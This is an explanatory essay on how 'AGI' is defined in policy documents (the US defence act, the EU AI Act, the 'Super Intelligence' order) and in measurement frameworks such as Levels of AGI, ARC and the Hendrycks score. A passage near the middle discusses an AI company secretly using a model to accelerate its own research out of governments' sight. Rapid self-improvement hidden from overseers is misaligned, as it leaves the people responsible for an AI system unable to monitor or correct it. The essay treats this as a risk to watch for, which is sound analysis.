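The bill did not need a precise definition, because the committee would only have studied the subject and written a strategy. Nobody would have gained or lost any rights when a system became AGI.

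Congress later included a version of the committee in the annual defence act, which became law in December 2025. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls it a committee on AGI in its headline. The enacted text, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), has a broader subject, "advanced artificial intelligence capabilities". It mentions AGI four times without defining it, though it does define "innovation ecosystem".

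Leaving out the definition probably does little harm here. The committee must make policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, "including" those that approach or achieve AGI, so its work covers such systems whatever its members call them. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Congress would have to define AGI if it wanted to ban, license or fund it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the same defence act, many of which are about adopting AI faster or setting standards for systems the military already uses.

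### How does the EU regulate general AI without mentioning human level?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is close to the weak sense of AGI. It can include a mediocre language model but excludes even the best chess engine.

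Companies that offer these models in the EU must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. The European Commission has issued guidelines to help companies work out whether they are covered. As a rough guide, a model counts if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

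Companies have stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", such as testing for serious dangers and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" for this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines. A company can argue that its model is an exception. The law defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced existing models, not with people.

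A regulator can therefore apply the law to GPT-6 Astra without deciding whether Astra is AGI in the human-level sense. The company knows roughly how much computing it used, and it is much easier to show that a model has a broad range of abilities than that it equals humans. The amount of computing measures danger only indirectly, since a better training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. But people can find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, which nobody could do reliably with the definition in the Microsoft contract.

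### What does "Super Intelligence" mean in US government documents?

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's reasons, including the claim that "today's frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate" parts of human intelligence.

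The reasons for the new name are about a few of the most advanced systems, but the definition in the order covers far more. SI means everything that already counts as AI under a federal law, which is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That includes spam filters and chess engines. A chess engine is not AGI even in the weak sense, but the US government's term for it is now "Super Intelligence".

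The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. Wiley, another law firm, adds in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are unless amended. This could change, because the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Wiley warns that federal documents may stop matching the terms in state laws and international standards.

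Some of that has already happened. Giella found federal web pages that use both names, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu of California said Congress would use "SI" only for the most advanced language models, and only once they had met or nearly met "the high bar of super intelligence".

In the same week as Lieu's remark, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress to ban superintelligence. A ban that borrowed the order's definition would cover spam filters, which Sanders clearly didn't mean. A careful drafter would write a separate definition, but people who heard about a ban on "super intelligence" might still wonder whether they could keep using their phones.

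### Does it follow from the impossibility of AGI that nobody should worry?

Confusion about the word also affects arguments over how dangerous AI is. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who later designed the ARC tests, argued that no machine would improve itself faster and faster until it far surpassed human abilities. One of his reasons, for which he cited the no-free-lunch theorem, was that general intelligence does not exist. He thought the idea of such a machine was misleading the public debate about AI risk and regulation.

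The theorem rules out general intelligence only in the strong sense. People who worry about an intelligence explosion picture a machine that is better than humans at programming, science and planning, and such a machine could be hopeless at most conceivable problems. Without the word "general", this step in the essay would be an invalid inference from "no method works on every conceivable problem" to "no machine will become much better than people at designing machines".

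Chollet also gave reasons that don't depend on the theorem. For example, he argued that people owe most of their abilities to civilisation rather than to their individual brains, and that science has advanced at a fairly steady rate even though far more people and money have gone into it. If this pattern also holds for AI research done by machines, an intelligence explosion is less likely.

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith use AGI in the human-level sense throughout. They argue that no machine will ever have the full range of human intelligence. Even if that argument were sound, which earlier sections gave reasons to doubt, the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, would need more support. A machine without the full range might still do enormous harm, for example by designing a new virus.

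### AGI is here and not much happened

Other people say that AGI has already arrived and that the world looks much the same, which can make new rules seem less urgent. Altman has voiced the pieces of this argument in public, although he hasn't put them together. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2024, he said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and matter much less. He expected that many of the safety concerns people had raised would not materialize when AGI arrived, and that superintelligence would still be a long way off. He later suggested on a podcast that OpenAI had built AGI and that it had not changed the world much.

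Altman has also become less supportive of strict rules. In May 2023, he told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that having to get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". His stated reason was that the United States might lose its lead in AI. He didn't claim that AGI had turned out to be harmless, so his testimony doesn't support a charge of equivocation.

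Anyone who combined these remarks into an argument would have to use "AGI" in two senses. AGI has clearly arrived only in the weak sense, while the proposals for strict rules were mostly about machines that can do nearly everything people do, or more. If each use of "AGI" is replaced with its meaning, the argument is that programs able to do many kinds of task have been around for years without causing a disaster, so there is no hurry to prepare for programs that can do almost any job.

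The experience of recent years is still some evidence that companies adopt AI more slowly than its abilities improve, and that people have time to notice problems and fix them. But it is weaker evidence about future systems if they can act with less supervision or help to build their successors. Rules also take time to write. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, so a government that waited until a more capable system had done serious damage would have no rules for a long time afterwards.

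### AGI is near, so the government must act at once

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI equipment the highest priority rating for defence orders, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first.

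The commission described AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are very different standards, and the human-level sense of AGI requires only the first. A system as good as an ordinary adult at everything would do a great deal of office work, but it would not beat the best physicists at physics or the best generals at strategy.

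Evidence that a weaker machine is close can seem to justify spending on a stronger one. If a model passes professional exams and does a few hours of office work by itself, that may show that machines are close to ordinary human ability. But the case for a wartime programme rests mainly on a machine that could outthink a rival country's best scientists and soldiers. Without the term "AGI", the argument would be that machines may soon match ordinary workers, that a machine better than every expert would give a country a decisive advantage, and that the government should therefore spend as if the stronger machine were coming soon.

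An argument that shifts from the weak sense of AGI to the strong one leaves out a claim about how quickly weak AGI would lead to strong AGI. A commission could argue openly, as the AI Futures Project does, that the transition would be quick, and critics could then ask about computing, data and experiments.

Rounds's bill had a milder version of the same idea. The committee's strategy for adopting AGI would have included "new or novel funding mechanisms", such as purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees. But the bill's definition of AGI required only the "potential" to match people, so an official could have asked for this funding for a system that was still some way from matching them. The version that became law covers only broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure, and refers to advanced or general-purpose AI instead of AGI.

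Sanders also thinks the situation is urgent but wants the government to do the opposite. Giella reports that he declared AI a national emergency and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. His argument doesn't depend on the word AGI, and it doesn't have the commission's problem. But the two proposals show that people can agree such a machine is coming soon and still disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks it would obey its owners has a reason to build it before China does, while someone who thinks nobody could control it has a reason to stop everyone, including their own country. They disagree about whether people could control it and whether other countries would stop too, and a more accurate forecast of when it will arrive wouldn't resolve either question.

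Governments can also have reason to act when the date is uncertain. A 10% chance of a dangerous machine within two years could easily justify paying inspectors, even if it didn't justify taking over the chip industry. The case for a measure depends on its cost and the size of the risk, and officials can estimate both without deciding what to call the machine.

### Should policy depend on AGI at all?

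The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that if a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, by any definition, governments and businesses would have no reason to do anything differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone at the first nuclear test could see that the bomb worked, and its military importance was immediately obvious. The effects of a new AI system depend on what people do with it afterwards. Companies have to build products around it, train their staff and change how they work. In a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work, not just replace the steam engine with an electric motor.

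They also distinguish what a system is able to do from the power it has. A very capable system with no access to money, weapons or important computers can do much less harm than a weaker one in charge of a power grid. Governments can therefore reduce the danger by controlling what people connect AI systems to. On this view, people can judge only in hindsight whether a system has transformed the world, so nobody can recognize it on the day of its release as the milestone they were waiting for.

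The history of the Microsoft contract supports part of this. Two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake could not make AGI work as a trigger for contract terms, and a legislature would probably find it at least as hard.

The best reply is that some important effects might not have to spread through the economy first. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without finding customers, rebuilding factories or waiting for a regulator. If the model makes the company much faster at building the next one, AI abilities could grow a great deal before most of the world has adopted the first. The company might also not tell anyone, so a government that waited for visible effects on jobs or productivity could miss this growth.

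Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with members of the AI Futures Project, both sides agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They still disagree about how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to run into limits outside the software, such as the need to test systems in the real world, while the AI Futures Project expects automated research to speed up progress considerably.

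Even if the AI Futures Project is right, governments would need to watch for one particular ability, doing AI research with little human help. A system could have this ability and still be unable to assemble a model car or run a shop, so it might not be AGI in the human-level sense. An inspector could ask a company how much of its research its models do and how much faster the work has become.

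## Definitions that set a measure or a threshold

Anyone who wants to say whether a system is AGI needs a testable definition, though an inspector can ask about one ability without mentioning AGI. The definition "able to do the cognitive tasks that humans can" leaves at least six choices open.

| Choice | A lower bar | A higher bar |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks? | Short tasks at a computer | Whole jobs, including physical work |
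| Which people? | One average adult | The best expert in each field, or all of humanity together |
| Doing or learning? | Does the tasks now | Also learns new ones as fast as a person |
| One system or many? | A collection of separate programs | A single system |
| Which tools? | Search, notes and other software | None |
| How reliably? | Succeeds half the time | Hardly ever fails |

Six choices with two options each give 64 definitions, and someone could call any of them "human-level". The same model can meet one definition but not another, depending on these choices. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can reportedly work alone for far longer if it only has to succeed half the time.

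### How do the Levels of AGI work?

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, was a co-author. The paper compared nine existing definitions and pointed out that the one Legg and Goertzel had made popular, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

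The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" places AI systems in a grid by performance and generality. A system is either narrow or general, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table shows some of the systems the paper placed in the grid.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
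| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
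| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. A program's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so ChatGPT was rated only "Emerging AGI" in 2023, although it could write short essays at the Competent level.

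The grid gives different names to claims that people often confuse. Morris and colleagues assign the Emerging level, which is close to the weak sense, to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI already existed. They think "Competent AGI" fits many of the older definitions best, and they match the definition in OpenAI's Charter to "Exceptional AGI". None of the levels is AGI in the strong sense, since even the Superhuman level requires only that a system outperform people.

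However, "Emerging AGI" still contains the word "AGI". A company could truthfully announce that its chatbot was AGI on Google DeepMind's scale, and a headline that left out "Emerging" would bring back the confusion between the weak and strong senses of the term.

The comparison group can also change unnoticed. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But their definition of Expert requires it to do better than 90% of people who have that skill, which is much harder.

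"Competent AGI" may also be harder to reach than it sounds. An ordinary adult is worse at law, programming and translation than the median professional in each field. If the list of tasks includes many specialised skills, no human would be Competent at most of it, and a machine that matched an ordinary adult would only be Emerging.

Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks a system would be tested on. They also leave open what share of the tasks it must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%. They don't decide whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. If learning is only one of hundreds of tasks, a system that can't learn could still pass.

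"Levels of AGI" proposes a "living" test to which people keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. It argues that building the test is too complex for one group and needs many points of view. A growing test is harder to train for, but a model's rating could fall from Competent to Emerging because the test had changed.

These gaps make it hard to assign current models a level. Astra is far above Emerging in mathematics, but whether it is Competent AGI depends on what else is on the list.

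Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, make generality a matter of degree too. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, and propose five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. These levels would help describe a system that is expert at forty kinds of task and very poor at sixty others.

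### What did Google DeepMind change in 2026?

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, supply part of what the grid lacked. Morris and Legg were among them. They divide human cognition into ten faculties:

- **Eight basic faculties:** perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning.
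- **Two that combine the others:** problem solving and social cognition.

They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of these will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

To test a system, evaluators would give it many tasks for each faculty. They would keep the tasks private so that developers couldn't train on them, and an independent group would check the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The evaluators would work out what percentage of the people the system beat on each faculty, which would give a profile of ten percentiles instead of a single score.

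The sample would be a cross-section of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This is a much lower standard than the 2023 standard of "skilled adults" wherever specialised knowledge matters. A model that answered legal questions as well as a first-year law student would outperform most of the sample but hardly any lawyers. A company that advertises a model as "90th percentile" therefore has to specify which group it was compared with.

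Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. The share would be one in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, and one in eleven if every two faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve. A system just above every median would have fewer weak spots than most people, but it would beat far fewer than half of people on all ten faculties at once.

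They also choose to test the whole system, including any tools built into it, because users get the whole system. They acknowledge that this can spoil a test. If a model looks up a historical date on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They say the people taking the test should at least have the same tools.

Burnell and colleagues never say which profile would count as AGI. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, they would want further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. Not specifying a profile avoids false precision, but it also lets each company choose its own.

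The published profiles were of imaginary systems because there were no good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework on Google's blog, they also launched a public competition to build such tests. Until there is a good test of learning, the framework can't be used to determine whether a model that can already do one task could learn a new one.

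### What does Chollet divide by what?

François Chollet argued in 2017 that general intelligence does not exist, but his *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a limited version that does. He thinks skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can increase it by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying endless training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

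Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

- $T$ is a task. The average runs over all the tasks in a chosen scope.
- $\omega_T$ is the value that the person doing the measuring places on the task.
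- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course.
- $G_{T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that one would still have to work out, given the system as it was at the start and the simplest program that does perfectly in training.
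- $P_T$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- $E_{T,C}$ is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training.

Each task contributes roughly the system's skill times the task's generalisation difficulty, divided by the sum of the system's priors and experience. Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.4, so its fraction is 0.5/0.5, or 1. The other needs 0.9, so its fraction is 0.5/1.0, or one half. The first system counts as twice as intelligent because it needed less experience to reach the same skill.

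Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line, where a simple rule that worked in the past can leave out something that matters later. The training data are two points, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both and is very short, but it fails if −0.1 turns out to be "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly.

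Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly for a real system because, like the Legg-Hutter measure, it uses the length of the shortest possible program. Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to approximate the idea by keeping priors and experience small and roughly equal for everyone. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people are thought to have from birth or soon after. There were 1,000 puzzles, and Chollet kept 200 of them private.

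A test-taker's score on ARC is the share of puzzles it solves, so ARC doesn't measure any of the quantities in the formula. Chollet listed this among the test's weaknesses and noted that nobody had shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else. He called his hopes for what an ARC solver could do "highly speculative".

### Does Chollet think humans are general?

Chollet says human intelligence is "only 'general' in a limited sense". People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or plan more than a few years ahead. They are good at puzzles about packing shapes in two dimensions, worse in three, and effectively unable to do them in four. They are almost perfect at finding a short route through a handful of points, but bad at finding the longest one.

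He compares this to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, yet people can also climb Everest and play basketball. That range is wide, but even a very fit person could not cope on the surface of Venus.

Chollet's definition rules out any shift to the strong sense. He cites the no-free-lunch theorem, rejects universal intelligence as a goal, and says that a measure of general AI should use human tasks and human performance as its reference. Anyone using his formula has to name a scope of tasks before calculating anything. But they choose the scope and the value of each task themselves, so two people can use the same formula and mean different things by "general".

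His definition also differs from the human-level sense because it considers how much training a machine needs. A machine that could do every human job after an enormous amount of training would meet the human-level sense but could score poorly on his. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in question-and-answer form, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

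The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, states the standard more simply in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026): AGI is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The latest test compares the number of moves that people and machines need in unfamiliar games. This is closer to Chollet's formula than the original puzzles were, but it counts only moves in the game, so a model can do any amount of computing between moves and still look efficient. That matters because *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

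The ARC Prize Foundation calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target", and it releases new tests as AI improves. It has also found a problem with the older ones. When it tested Gemini 3 on them, the model's written reasoning matched each number to the right colour, although nobody had explained the colour code or mentioned ARC. The foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. The foundation's definition of AGI has stayed the same, but "beat ARC" has meant three different things since 2019, and readers can't tell which one is meant from a headline like "AI beats AGI test".

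### What does an "AGI score" of 57% mean?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Its 33 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Gary Marcus, who had made the bet with Brundage.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on different tests correlate. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Their definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the score.

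| Ability | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding typing errors | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Algebra and calculus problems | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip with awkward constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Putting made-up words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
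| Storing long-term memories | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Listing uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Finding a way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Telling whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

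A score of 100% would mean AGI. Neither model scored any points for storing new memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider this failure perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI. Developers often compensate by letting a model reread a very long record or search a database, but Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" that can create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would include built-in tools in the assessment. The two groups could therefore judge a model that keeps excellent notes differently, even if they agreed about everything it could do.

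The scores are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. On Epoch AI's separate index of AI capability, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Scores can't be converted between the two scales, but 57% no longer fairly describes the best models.

This definition separates the senses well in most respects. A system that merely handles many kinds of task can score far below 100%, as GPT-4 did, and reaching 100% doesn't require being good at every possible task. Hendrycks and colleagues also name other ideas separately, such as "Replacement AI" for AI that makes human labour obsolete and "Recursive AI" for AI that can do all AI research by itself. They say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, so a reader who takes 100% to mean that machines can do everyone's job has changed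 its meaning.

The definition refers to a "well-educated" adult, which most people would take to mean someone with something like a degree. But Hendrycks and colleagues explain near the end that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus or can't keep a beat, so people who meet the threshold are much rarer than people who fit the definition.

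*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI on how well they can settle disputes, rates this kind highly for specifying precisely which people it means. That seems too generous, given the two meanings of "well-educated". The paper also points out that the definition doesn't say whether a system may wait for a prompt, which matters to anyone who thinks general intelligence requires acting on one's own initiative.

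### A worked example with two profiles

The method of combining scores can matter as much as the choice of abilities to test. As an example, we can compare two invented systems, Steady and Uneven, with the median score of a sample of people on the same five tests.

| | Steady | Uneven | Median person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 70 | 95 | 60 |
| Mathematics | 70 | 95 | 50 |
| Reasoning | 70 | 90 | 75 |
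| Memory | 70 | 20 | 85 |
| Speed | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | |
| Lowest score | 70 | 20 | |

Both systems have the same average, but Uneven has a very poor memory. Here is what happens under four possible rules for calling a system AGI.

| Rule | Steady | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 65 | AGI | AGI |
| No score below 60 | AGI | Not AGI |
| At or above the human median on at least four tests | Not AGI | AGI |
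| At or above the human median on all five | Not AGI | Not AGI |

Steady fails the four-test rule because people beat it at reasoning and memory. Uneven passes because people beat it only at memory. The four-test rule resembles the Levels of AGI, which require a given percentile on "most" tasks. The five-test rule resembles one of Burnell and colleagues' profiles.

Two companies could build these systems, and each could choose a rule under which only its own system was AGI, without lying about a score or changing the list of abilities.

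A person with the median score on every test would average 62, with a lowest score of 40, and so would fail both rules that use fixed marks. Without results from people, nobody knows whether a mark like 60 or 65 is above or below human level.

### Should every ability count equally?

The equal weights in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme produce some odd comparisons. Speed counts as much as mathematics, and moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately counts for 1% of the total, the same as planning. They say that any total requires weights, that equal weights prioritize breadth, and that other choices could be reasonable.

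Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to taking an average at all, because great strength in one ability can then make up for having none of another. Fourati's alternative is a family of averages:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the $n$th root. As $p$ falls further, it approaches the lowest score. Steady gets 70 whatever $p$ is. Uneven gets 70 at $p=1$, about 61 at $p=0$ and about 49 at $p=-1$, and its result approaches 20 as $p$ keeps falling.

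Fourati calculates that GPT-5's score drops from 58% (one point above Hendrycks and colleagues' total) to 16% at $p=0$ and to 0% at $p=-1$. The 16% is less informative than it looks because it depends heavily on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for zeros. GPT-5 scored zero on storing memories, and without the substitution, multiplying by that score would make the whole $p=0$ result zero. Counting the zero as 1% would raise the result from 16% to about 39%.

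Fourati prefers to average the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. One argument for this is that 24% is closer to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the ARC test. But there is no reason for percentages on two unrelated scales to agree.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already accepted the main point. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. The objection also doesn't apply to the threshold itself, because an average can reach 100% only if every ability does, whatever the weights, so no strength can hide a weakness at that point. The weights do matter for claims such as "57% of the way to AGI", which people can easily mistake for a distance or a share of human jobs.

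### Do tests for people work on machines?

A good result on an intelligence test is weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person. In 2019, Chollet warned that developers could study a human test, work out how to solve each type of question and write the solutions into a program, which would then display the developers' intelligence rather than its own. He also argued against using psychologists' lists of abilities as a strict template for AI, and against testing things that people learn through experience, such as reading and writing. Three of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, worth 30% of the score, consist mostly of things learned that way.

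Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They describe tasks instead of relying on a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. To detect whether a model has trained on the answers, they suggest rewording the questions or asking similar ones. They also test many narrow abilities directly, so a strength in one area is less likely to hide a weakness in another.

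The drawback of this flexibility is that the score depends on who gives it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that people can make their own estimates and that readers can decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. Two careful graders could therefore put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold.

Burnell and colleagues cite this definition and Chollet's as examples of earlier work that doesn't cover the whole of human cognition or compare machines with people rigorously enough. They propose giving people and machines the same private tasks, which would show whether a machine outscored people on those tasks but not whether the tasks measured the same ability in both. Morris and colleagues made that point about psychological tests in 2023, saying that researchers should first check whether such tests were suitable for computers at all.

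A good profile also can't show that a system will do a particular job well. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how each faculty relates to real-world performance, and that anyone planning to use a system for a job should also test it on that job.

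## Specifying the tasks or replacing the word

Any score for general intelligence depends on which tasks the testers choose. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes that choice part of the definition. On this view, "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, how much each one counts, a way of scoring performance and a limit on resources. Majumdar writes the full claim as $\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$.

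Suppose a company says that its office assistant is AGI. The table shows what it would have to add.

| Symbol | Meaning | The company's claim |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | The system | The office assistant |
| $\mathcal{T}$ | The task family, meaning all the tasks that could come up | Jobs that staff at an accounting firm do on a computer |
| $\mu$ | The task distribution, meaning how much weight each task gets | How often each job came up in the firm's records last year |
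| $\Pi$ | The performance measure | A senior accountant's mark, from 0 to 1 |
| $B$ | The resource budget | Two hours and $20 of computing per job, with the firm's usual software |

The system must then meet nine requirements. The first is breadth:

$$\Pr_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\ge\theta\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

- $\tau$ is a task drawn at random from the distribution.
- $\theta$ is the pass mark.
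- $\delta$ is the share of tasks that the system may fail.

If the pass mark is 0.8 and the allowance is 5%, the assistant must score at least 0.8 on at least 95% of the firm's jobs. It must also learn new tasks with limited practice, benefit from experience with earlier tasks, and cope with combined tasks and small changes. It has to work from broad goals, do better with tools than without them, judge its own chances of success accurately, and obey rules. Oddly, an assistant that did almost perfect work without tools would not qualify, because tools have to raise the average score by a fixed amount.

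The completed breadth claim is easy to test. If the assistant fails 20 of 1,000 jobs drawn at random from the records, its true failure rate is almost certainly below 5%. But it is now obviously a claim about accounting, and few people would call such a system AGI. The definition doesn't require the tasks to be varied. Majumdar says the breadth requirement rules out systems with a single skill, but a chess engine could meet it if the only tasks were chess positions. People who use the notation have to specify their tasks, but it doesn't determine which tasks would make a system general, and people who use AGI in the strong, human-level and weak senses disagree about that.

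### Can a small change in the tasks remove the property?

One of Majumdar's theorems concerns changes in the mix of tasks. Suppose the assistant can't read handwritten receipts, which the firm never used to receive. If these receipts come to make up 6% of the assistant's jobs, it will fail more than 5% of the time and will no longer be AGI by the company's definition, although the other 94% of its work hasn't changed.

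The theorem doesn't support Majumdar's conclusion that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, because its proof requires a change larger than the share of failures allowed. If the assistant fails 2% of its jobs and may fail 5%, no change affecting less than 3% of its jobs can put it over the limit. A tiny change can do so only when a system is already at the limit, as with any pass mark. A theorem about robustness has a similar flaw. Its proof counts a system as not robust if a change to the tasks makes it worse at any share of them, however small, even though the definition permits a certain share.

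Majumdar's main conclusion, that no system is AGI independently of a task distribution, follows more from the definition than from any theorem. The proof takes one task that a system does well and another that it does badly, then considers two distributions, each made up entirely of one of those tasks. This shows that performance depends on the tasks, which nobody denies, but it doesn't rule out agreeing on a standard set of tasks. "Water boils at 100°C" leaves out the air pressure, but everyone knows it means at sea level. "This system is AGI" could be just as clear if researchers had a similar convention. Majumdar is right about how people use the term now, because no such convention exists.

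Majumdar also calls AGI timelines "category errors". That criticism applies to a forecast of "AGI by 2030" that doesn't specify what counts as AGI, but much less to the Metaculus questions, which list the tests a system must pass.

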